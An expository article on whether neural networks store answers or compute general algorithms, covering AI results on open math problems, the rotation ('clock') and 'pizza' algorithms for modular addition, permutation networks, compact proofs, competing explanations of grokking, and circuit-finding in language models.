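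*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but notes that no algorithm can compute, for every C-RASP task, how long the training strings must be to guarantee success at all lengths. For a version with limited precision, this length is computable but can be exponentially large. Actual transformers start to generalize to longer strings at much shorter training lengths, and the theory does not yet fully explain why. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may exist without being easy for training to find, because a large network with random initial weights is likely to mix many computations together.

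### Problems that nobody had solved

Leading models have moved well beyond school arithmetic since these tests began. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center), places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must discover by acting. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9% and acted more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Memorized moves would be of little use if the rules are new, but general methods of exploring would help, and a model can learn those in training.

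Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test, because an answer nobody has found cannot be in the training text. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal versions of the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts this proof among the AI results that resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months. A model might have solved an obscure problem by finding a forgotten solution in its training text, but that is implausible for problems this famous.

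A single counterexample can settle some open problems, and a model might find one by trying many candidates. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 78 of the results, or 21%, as counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement by argument. djbinder found a similar share of counterexamples among AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the share among human solutions over the past decade.

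The proofs do draw on stored methods. One of OpenAI's October papers showed that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve result. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and noted that human mathematicians, too, are said to rely on a few tricks. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) credits the papers with clever new ideas. Stored techniques can produce new answers, just as a student who has memorized the steps of long division can use them on numbers they have never divided before.

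These results don't amount to a general algorithm for open problems either. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result typically took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is more computation than one would expect if the model were looking up the answers.

Models do less well at research where success is harder to define. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stay with their first attempt. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a twelve-week study in which 936 AI agents wrote and reviewed studies. The agents reliably checked results when they ran the code, but they had few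 new ideas.

The proofs also reuse ideas, which is different from reciting an answer. One possible reason for the gap is that success is defined exactly in a mathematical problem, whereas in a research task the model often has to decide what is worth trying. In October, Hong and colleagues also found better results on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention more directly by asking models to improve on a training method and comparing the results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent it.

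## The algorithm found inside a small network trained on modular addition

Tests on new problems show whether a network's answers generalize, but not how the network produces them. If the network is small enough, researchers can find out by examining its weights. Networks that add modulo 113 are the best-studied case.

Power and colleagues already saw signs of structure when they discovered grokking. When they mapped the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay along a loop. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay, which keeps the weights small. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the network needed less than half as much training data with weight decay as with most other settings. Grokking was most pronounced when there was barely enough data. When the network trained on about a quarter of the permutation table,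 removing another percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together.

Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer for 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay. The network converts each of the two input numbers into a list of 128 values, called an embedding, and combines the lists using four attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention step. The result goes through 512 neurons. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

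### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and at frequency 14 they are 14 places apart.

The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle. The attention heads and neurons then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

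`cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)`

`sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)`

Finally, the output weights compare this total angle with the angle of each candidate answer c:

`cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)`

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. The network never has to subtract p, because a full turn returns to the starting angle.

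Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, at frequency 1. Each step is 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The identities give a cosine of 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975 for the total. These belong to the angle 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The scores for all seven answers, at each of the three distinct frequencies, are:

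| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency gives the right answer, but adding several widens its margin over the wrong answers, which matters more when the modulus is large. Modulo 113, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.6.

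The identities require multiplication, but a neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows how a simpler network can multiply by having each neuron square its total. The square of x + y contains the product 2xy. It also contains x² and y², but each neuron shifts its waves by a different random amount, so these terms cancel when the network adds up the outputs of many neurons. One can write down suitable weights for the whole network without any training.

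### Evidence from the weights

A Fourier transform splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. A table of unrelated answers would be spread over all the frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

They then checked each step of the proposed algorithm. The weights between the neurons and the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93 to 98% of the variation in the signals that these weights pick up from the neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency.

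A pattern in the weights could still be irrelevant to the output, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the error. Removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers blocked the ten patterns between the neurons and the scores, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer equal probability.

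This shows that at least one network trained on a random split adds by rotation. The experiments of Hu and colleagues had left open how such networks work. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other depths, moduli and amounts of training data.

Researchers can miss an algorithm by looking for the wrong pattern. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found the same rotation after relabeling the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, they again lie on a circle, and the network uses only a few frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*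 (2026) found the trigonometric method in an image generator that takes pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their sum.

### The algorithm before the jump in accuracy

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in earlier versions of the same network. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its scores. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when those five are removed, so it measures how well the network does without the algorithm.

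Up to about epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with ordinary training error, so the network was memorizing. From then until epoch 9,400, ordinary error on training and held-out pairs barely changed. But excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network was coming to depend on the five frequencies. Held-out accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized answers disappeared from the weights.

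For thousands of epochs, then, a held-out test would have suggested that the network was only memorizing, even though the algorithm was already forming. A network can fail on unseen inputs even when its weights contain a general algorithm, because stored answers can outweigh the algorithm's output.

Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires knowing the final algorithm. *Two Speeds of Learning* used measures that require only the right answers, such as how easily a simple classifier can separate the network's internal states by answer. These also improved gradually before held-out accuracy jumped. Weight decay probably drives the switch, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) found that the embedding concentrates on a few frequencies while the weights shrink.

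### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They call adding angles the clock method and the alternative the pizza method.

A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then averages the two points. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4 o'clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2 o'clock and that of the third towards 8 o'clock, all on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which amounts to finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices. The score for answer c is

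`|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))`

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, even though their sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still prone to error.

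The networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right when restricted to one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six. On single circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza method depended on its attention step. The clock requires multiplication, which ordinary attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues forced the network to attend equally to both numbers, it learned the pizza, which needs only absolute values. As they moved from equal to ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock.

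Zhong and colleagues had described how the neurons turn the midpoint into a score only by listing the neurons' outputs for every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the whole area under the curve, which equals two-thirds of cos(w(a + b − c)). The same explanation fitted another 150 networks.

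Both methods are general algorithms, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of a single, more abstract one. But many networks do not closely match either method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained across a range of attention strengths met their strict standard for circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve and could still reach perfect held-out accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues left their methods for later work.

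### Rival accounts of permutation networks

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations, and performing two in a row is equivalent to performing a single permutation. The table of results for every ordered pair has 14,400 entries. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on a random 40% of them, which leaves 8,640 for testing. Every permutation appears in training, so the test contains only new pairings of permutations the network has already seen.

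Two research groups studied the same kind of network on this task and disagreed about how it works. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalized the rotation algorithm, proposing that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. In their account, neurons check simple facts about the combined permutation, such as whether it sends object 1 to position 5. A neuron assigns a number to each of the two input permutations, and the numbers cancel if the fact is true. With five objects and five positions, there are 25 such facts, which together identify the answer. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern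 left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Other changes to the neurons were harmless or harmful, as the account predicted.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of points in space, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A neuron's value depends on where one of these points goes, which is why the neuron seems to check a single object. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network that Stander and colleagues' account could not fit. The results were in the same direction, so passing those tests was weak evidence for that account.

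### Training with wrong answers

A network can contain a general algorithm and stored answers at the same time. Doshi and colleagues produced such networks on purpose by training them on addition modulo 97 with some random labels. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible number pairs and assigned random answers to 35% of those training pairs, or about 1,650. The network could only memorize these answers.

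Without weight decay, a network with 500 neurons learned nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all held-out pairs right. Doshi and colleagues then measured how periodic each neuron's weights were, meaning how closely they followed a single frequency. The neurons formed two groups, one highly periodic and one not.

To test what each group did, the researchers removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, the network gradually stopped giving the memorized wrong answers but stayed accurate on held-out pairs and on correctly labeled training pairs. When they started with the most periodic neurons, the network lost the ability to add but still gave the memorized wrong answers. Memorization and addition therefore depended on largely separate neurons.

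With enough weight decay, almost all the neurons became periodic. The network then gave the true sum even for pairs with wrong training labels, so it scored about 65% on its training data and 100% on held-out pairs. With still stronger weight decay, it learned to add, then lost the ability as its weights shrank towards zero. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output during training, left the non-periodic neurons in place but reduced their influence. A network may therefore stop giving stored answers while still containing the type of neuron that stores them.

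The researchers could separate the neurons because they knew that the algorithm for modular addition is periodic. For most tasks, nobody knows in advance what a general algorithm would look like in the weights.

### Proofs shorter than checking every case

The disagreement over permutations shows that explanations need a stricter test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input can always prove this, but it requires no understanding. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, for example by showing that the network handles many inputs in the same way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method tests an explanation's simplicity as well as its accuracy.

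The idea is directly relevant to the difference between lookup and computation. If a network had stored each answer separately, a proof would probably have to check each answer separately. A much shorter proof has to use something the cases share.

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give much more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that receives the most. Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that uses part of the explanation takes about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95%. An even shorter proof takes 2²¹ and guarantees only 70%. The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation doesn't account for small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst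 possible combination of these irregularities, even if in practice they mostly cancel.

For the permutation task, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, much like the estimator that ARC hopes to build. Unlike that estimator, the program must return a minimum accuracy that is guaranteed even if the explanation is false. Using their own explanation, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they tested, in an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and many of these, on inspection, did not match the explanation. Yip and colleagues similarly bounded the error of the neurons in a pizza network without running them on every pair.

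A short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it. The proof based on Stander and colleagues' account could guarantee no more than 0% accuracy for every network, even though the account describes real features of the neurons. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn the account into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

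## Training experiments on why stored answers give way to an algorithm

In grokking, a network replaces its stored answers with a rule even though it already gets every training pair right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to weight decay.

The network's training error keeps falling as the right answer's score rises further above the others, so training enlarges the scores, usually by enlarging the weights. Weight decay counters this by adding a penalty proportional to the squared weight norm (the sum of the squares of all the weights). The network can reduce both error and penalty by relying more on whichever circuit produces larger scores from the same norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

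If the rule is more efficient than the stored answers but takes longer to form, the network memorizes first and generalizes later. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation with two lookup tables, each with an adjustable strength. One table was right on all inputs and the other only on the training inputs. Grokking appeared when the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to grow. When it was less efficient, it never took over, and when both tables grew equally fast, there was no delay. Since both circuits are tables, the explanation depends only on efficiency and speed of growth, and doesn't require the circuit that takes over to compute anything.

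### A critical number of examples

Suppose that the rule needs a squared norm of R to produce scores of a given size, however many training examples there are. Suppose also that each stored answer adds s to the squared norm. Storing D answers then costs sD, and the rule is cheaper when

`D > R / s`

Suppose the rule has a fixed penalty of R = 900 and each stored pair adds s = 0.75, figures chosen only for illustration. The penalties for storage and the rule are equal at 1,200 pairs, about 9% of the table for addition modulo 113. With 600 training pairs, the storage penalty is 450, half the rule's. With the 3,830 pairs that Nanda and colleagues used, it is about 2,870, more than three times the rule's. The strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties equally, so it can change how long the switch takes but not the critical dataset size.

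Stored answers can share weights, so the resources they need don't necessarily grow linearly with the number of answers. The argument holds as long as those resources eventually exceed R, which may not happen if the whole table is small.

Varma and colleagues compared the weight norms that memorization and the rotation algorithm need to produce scores of a given size. They trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorize, and others on so much data that the rotation algorithm accounted for over 95% of the size of their scores. The norm needed for memorization increased with the number of random answers, while the norm needed for the algorithm stayed flat as the training data grew. The results varied considerably between networks with different random starting weights.

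### Returning to memorization

The theory predicts that a network that can add will go back to memorizing if it continues training on too few pairs. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the full addition table and then on a small part of it, where addition still gave every correct answer. When that part was below a certain size, the networks lost the ability to add other pairs, while their training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop in accuracy on the other pairs was sharp and came at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay. Many of the other tasks they tried showed similar drops.

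This is the strongest evidence for the theory. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, but in this experiment the researchers only removed examples.

Near the critical training-set size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so the theory allows but does not require a network to keep both and generalize only partly. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with partial accuracy on held-out pairs, including one at 83%. Others were partly right for a long time before they generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that a more efficient version of the rule had formed.

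The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that began with random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned to add kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical size oversimplified.

The hundred-bit addition rule takes fewer bits to write down than a list of 15 answers. But a network may still need a large weight norm to carry out a short rule. For addition, the rule requires a lower norm than storing the answers only when there are hundreds of pairs or more.

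### Evidence that the weight norm matters

If weight decay drives the switch, the weight norm should fall before the network generalizes. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 combinations of settings on modular addition and division, and tracked the norm in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a noticeable delay between memorization and generalization, the norm fell between the two, to a median of 0.42 times its value at memorization. Across the whole experiment, doubling the training data made networks generalize about four times as fast, while doubling their width made them only 1.2 times as fast. The effect of data fits the idea that storing answers requires a larger norm with every added example.

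Nearly all of Kataria's networks generalized when weight decay was at least 1.0, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable below a threshold of about 1.0. But some networks below that threshold did generalize, and every run stopped after 150,000 steps, so weak weight decay may only delay generalization rather than prevent it.

Manir and Rupa (2026) report in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* that too much weight decay can also prevent generalization. None of their five four-layer networks of one type generalized with weight decay of 0.002, while all five in a second group did with 0.0005. However, the second group was also wider and had a higher learning rate. In a smaller test, with one run per configuration, five networks generalized at similar average weight sizes even though the delay before they generalized differed greatly.

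In these studies, researchers only observed the norm, which might be a by-product of whatever causes the switch. Truong and colleagues controlled it directly by rescaling all the weights after every step to hold it at a chosen value. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, with 16 runs for each setting. Without rescaling, the networks generalized at a norm of about 55, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs.

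| Norm held at | Median steps to generalize, learning rate 0.001 | Median steps to generalize, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (15% below usual) | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 (usual) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (15% above usual) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (30% above usual) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every norm in the table, so the usual value is just the one the falling norm has reached by the time they generalize, not a threshold they have to cross. Over most of the range, the waiting time grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each 10% increase in the norm. With a limit of 20,000 steps and the lower learning rate, no network at the highest norm would have generalized, and the experimenters might have concluded that a high norm prevents generalization. Truong and colleagues had drawn that conclusion from earlier, shorter runs.

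Rescaling the weights only once had little effect because the norm soon drifted back. Truong and colleagues also found that the faster generalization at low norms looked the same as the effect of stronger weight decay. Weight decay cannot reproduce the delay at high norms, so the high-norm runs are better evidence that the norm itself matters.

The total norm may still be too crude a measure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) measured the norm of only the part of the weights that can change slightly without affecting the training outputs. Weight decay can shrink this part without raising training error. The study compared nine training set-ups on addition modulo 31, including several that do not follow the exact direction in which the error falls. By the end of training, the norm of this part averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 in set-ups that generalized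 and between 26 and 135 in those that only memorized.

Some set-ups added a second push on the weights, at right angles to the normal one. The network generalized when this push changed at random with every step, but only memorized when it always pointed the same way. This fits the weight-decay account, since a constant push can hold in place weight that decay would otherwise remove. But among runs with the same set-up, the measure did not predict which would generalize.

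### Generalization without weight decay

Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) added examples in which the norm increased throughout training, including a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. Grokking therefore does not always require a falling norm.

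Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest, but did not test, that ordinary training itself favors efficient circuits, adding a weaker push to that of weight decay. That would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay but still happens. Kumar and colleagues' main examples use squared error, which stops rewarding larger outputs once they match their targets, so those examples also lack one of the two forces in Varma and colleagues' account.

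Weight decay may help a network keep a general rule even when the network can learn the rule without it. In one experiment in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay generalized but later became less accurate on new inputs. With a small amount of weight decay, accuracy stayed near its peak.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) also reports generalization with rising weight norms and no weight decay. The experiments used distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher could already add modulo 113, and the student learned addition modulo 107 from as little as 20% of the pairs. Without the teacher, networks trained on that much data did not generalize within 30,000 steps. The result shows that a network can implement a rule while its weight norm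 grows, but it is weak evidence about how a network finds a rule without a teacher, because the teacher's outputs carry more information than the correct answers alone.

Singh and colleagues put the critical amount of data at about 25% of the table and say generalization is impossible below it. But Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 pairs, only 12% of its table, and it generalized fully after 18 million epochs. The 25% figure probably reflects the length of the runs more than the point where storing answers becomes more efficient than using the rule.

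*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) tested whether the way a network's norm changes during training is enough to make it generalize. Howe gave networks that were learning addition modulo 97 a second objective, which rewarded them for representing pairs with the same sum in similar ways. This made their norms two to three times as large as usual, but 22 of 30 still generalized. Howe then trained 15 ordinary networks while forcing their norms to follow the ones recorded in those runs. None generalized within 50,000 epochs, including one that followed the norm of a network that had generalized after 9,800.

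Copying the norm therefore did not reproduce the benefit, but the norm may still matter. The copied norms were between 105 and 150, compared with about 50 in ordinary runs. When Truong and colleagues held a similar type of network 20% above its usual norm, it took a median of about 100,000 steps to generalize, twice Howe's step limit. Howe therefore treats the copied-norm result as a limit on their delay law, not a contradiction of it. When Howe kept the second objective and held the norm at 45, all ten networks generalized, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed.

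The content of the second objective also mattered. When it grouped pairs by their difference instead of their sum, 14 of 15 networks generalized. Subtraction uses the same waves as addition but combines them differently. When the groups were random, none of 20 networks generalized, although the objective had the same form and strength. All ten ordinary networks also generalized, so grouping by sum did not improve reliability, but it produced the fastest runs. One took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for an ordinary network with the same starting weights. The time to generalize thus depends on which internal features a network is forming as well as on its norm.

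### From fixed to learned features

Features are the quantities a network computes from its input and combines into an answer. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data using the more or less random features it started with, and only later learns features suited to the task.

The early phase is called lazy training. The weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

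`f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)`

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives how much the output for input x changes with each weight. In this phase, its entries act as fixed features, and training only adjusts how much of each to use. With enough weights, a network can fit its training data this way and still be wrong on new inputs.

Multiplying the network's output by a large number makes training lazier. With a multiplier of 100, each weight needs to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output, so the network can fit the data before its features have changed much. Kumar and colleagues found that larger multipliers lengthened the grokking delay and smaller ones removed it. Changing the multiplier alone eliminated grokking in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

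In the main example, the answer depends on the square of one weighted sum of the inputs. With 100 input numbers, a network with fixed features needs on the order of 100², or 10,000, examples to generalize, while one that learns features needs on the order of 100. Between these amounts, the network can fit the data early but has to learn new features before it does well on unseen inputs. With far more data, held-out accuracy improves at the same time as training accuracy.

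This account also explains some of the evidence about weight norms. Large starting weights make training lazier, so they can delay generalization even if the network doesn't need a smaller norm to generalize. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise says that the correlation between norm and grokking is widely observed but the causal relationship is unclear.

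On the standard tasks, a network's features start to change before its accuracy jumps. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, between 5% and 50% of the improvement in the networks' internal states for held-out inputs came before accuracy on those inputs began to rise. During that period, the final layer was adapting mainly to the training examples, so it made little use of the better features on new inputs.

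The same paper questions a well-known case of grokking that Kumar and colleagues also use as support. In that experiment, networks started with weights more than four times the normal size and trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 images in MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset. Their features got worse at first, and the networks ended at about 80% accuracy, compared with nearly 98% for a much simpler method. With normal weights and all the data, the delay disappeared.

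| Finding | Circuit efficiency | Change from fixed to learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Networks return to memorizing on a small dataset | Predicted | Not addressed |
| Networks generalize without weight decay while the norm grows | Needs another cause | Explained |
| Scaling down the output removes the delay | Not addressed | Predicted |
| Holding the norm high lengthens the delay | Compatible | Compatible |
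| Features improve before accuracy jumps | Compatible | Contradicts the strict version |

The clamping experiments fit both accounts. Large weights slow down changes in the features, as Kumar and colleagues argue. They also produce large scores, which leave almost no training error, so a more efficient circuit could reduce it only slightly.

The accounts partly explain different things. Circuit efficiency concerns which solution training settles on, and Varma and colleagues say they have not explained why the rule forms slowly. The change in features could explain the slowness, but it doesn't explain why a network with good features would lose them when its dataset shrinks. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two ideas. It describes a fast phase in which the network fits the training data with nearly fixed features, then a slow phase in which the weight norm falls while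 the data stay fitted. In this account, weight decay starts or speeds up feature learning.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language models train on most of their text only about once, so they cannot train for thousands of epochs on examples they have already memorized. They also need many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues expect these to differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Modular addition is unusual because it has one inefficient solution that is learned quickly and one efficient solution that is learned slowly, with nothing in between. Without that gap, there is less reason to expect a sudden switch from one solution to another.

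Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published versions from different stages of training. They counted a text as memorized once the model's prediction error on it fell and stayed low. They briefly trained ten versions to follow instructions, then tested them on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects. Scores in each field began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized a good deal of text from that field. Mathematics and code required more memorized text than the other fields.

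Li and colleagues sorted texts by when the error settled and questions by when the answers became consistently right, then matched the text groups to the question groups by content. The model learned to answer the questions long after the error on the matching texts had settled, and the delay was longer for texts it had memorized later. The researchers call this local grokking, because it happens at different times for different material.

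The comparison with small networks is loose. A low prediction error does not show that the model has stored a text, because, as Li and colleagues note, the error can be low on text the model has not yet trained on. Sorting questions by when the model learned them also makes accuracy within each group rise abruptly, even if the model improves smoothly overall. Finally, answering the questions is a different task from predicting the training text, whereas the small networks' held-out sums are the same task as their training sums.

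Their evidence from inside the model avoids some of these problems. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Among texts on which the model's error had already leveled off, the sequences of experts used for different texts became more similar as training continued. This suggests that the model was replacing text-specific processing with shared processing, though it does not show what the experts compute. The similarity also correlated with benchmark scores, but many quantities would correlate with them across only ten versions of a steadily improving model.

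Networks can also change in the opposite direction, from a general method to stored answers. Varma and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers first learned to find answers in their prompts, which is a general method, and later switched to answers stored in their weights. With weight decay, the transformers kept the general method, as one would expect if it is the more efficient of the two.

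If the circuit efficiency explanation applies to language models, each kind of problem should have its own critical dataset size. The same model would then store answers for kinds of problems that appear in only a few variations and learn a rule for those that appear in many. None of these experiments measured a critical dataset size in a language model.

Total weight norm would probably be the wrong measure for comparing stored answers with an algorithm in language models. Many of these models use layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passed between layers and so cancels much of the effect of larger weights. When Truong and colleagues added layer normalization to a small transformer, the total norm at the point of generalization varied between training set-ups. Only the norm of the final weights, which turn the network's internal state into scores, stayed nearly constant. Holding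 that norm above its usual value delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two.

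## Arithmetic and factual recall inside language models

Nanda and colleagues read an algorithm off the weights of a one-layer network, but a language model has far too many weights for anyone to do the same. Researchers usually start by finding the parts of the model that a task depends on, then try to work out what those parts do. This approach has revealed a good deal of structure in how models do arithmetic but much less in how they recall single facts.

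### How researchers locate a circuit

Activation patching copies part of one model run into another. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers and records the output of every neuron and attention head. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one component's output with its recorded value from the second prompt. If the model's answer shifts towards the second prompt's answer, the component carries information that the answer depends on.

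Nikankin and colleagues paired prompts such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, with others such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. For this pair, a component's effect is

`½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]`

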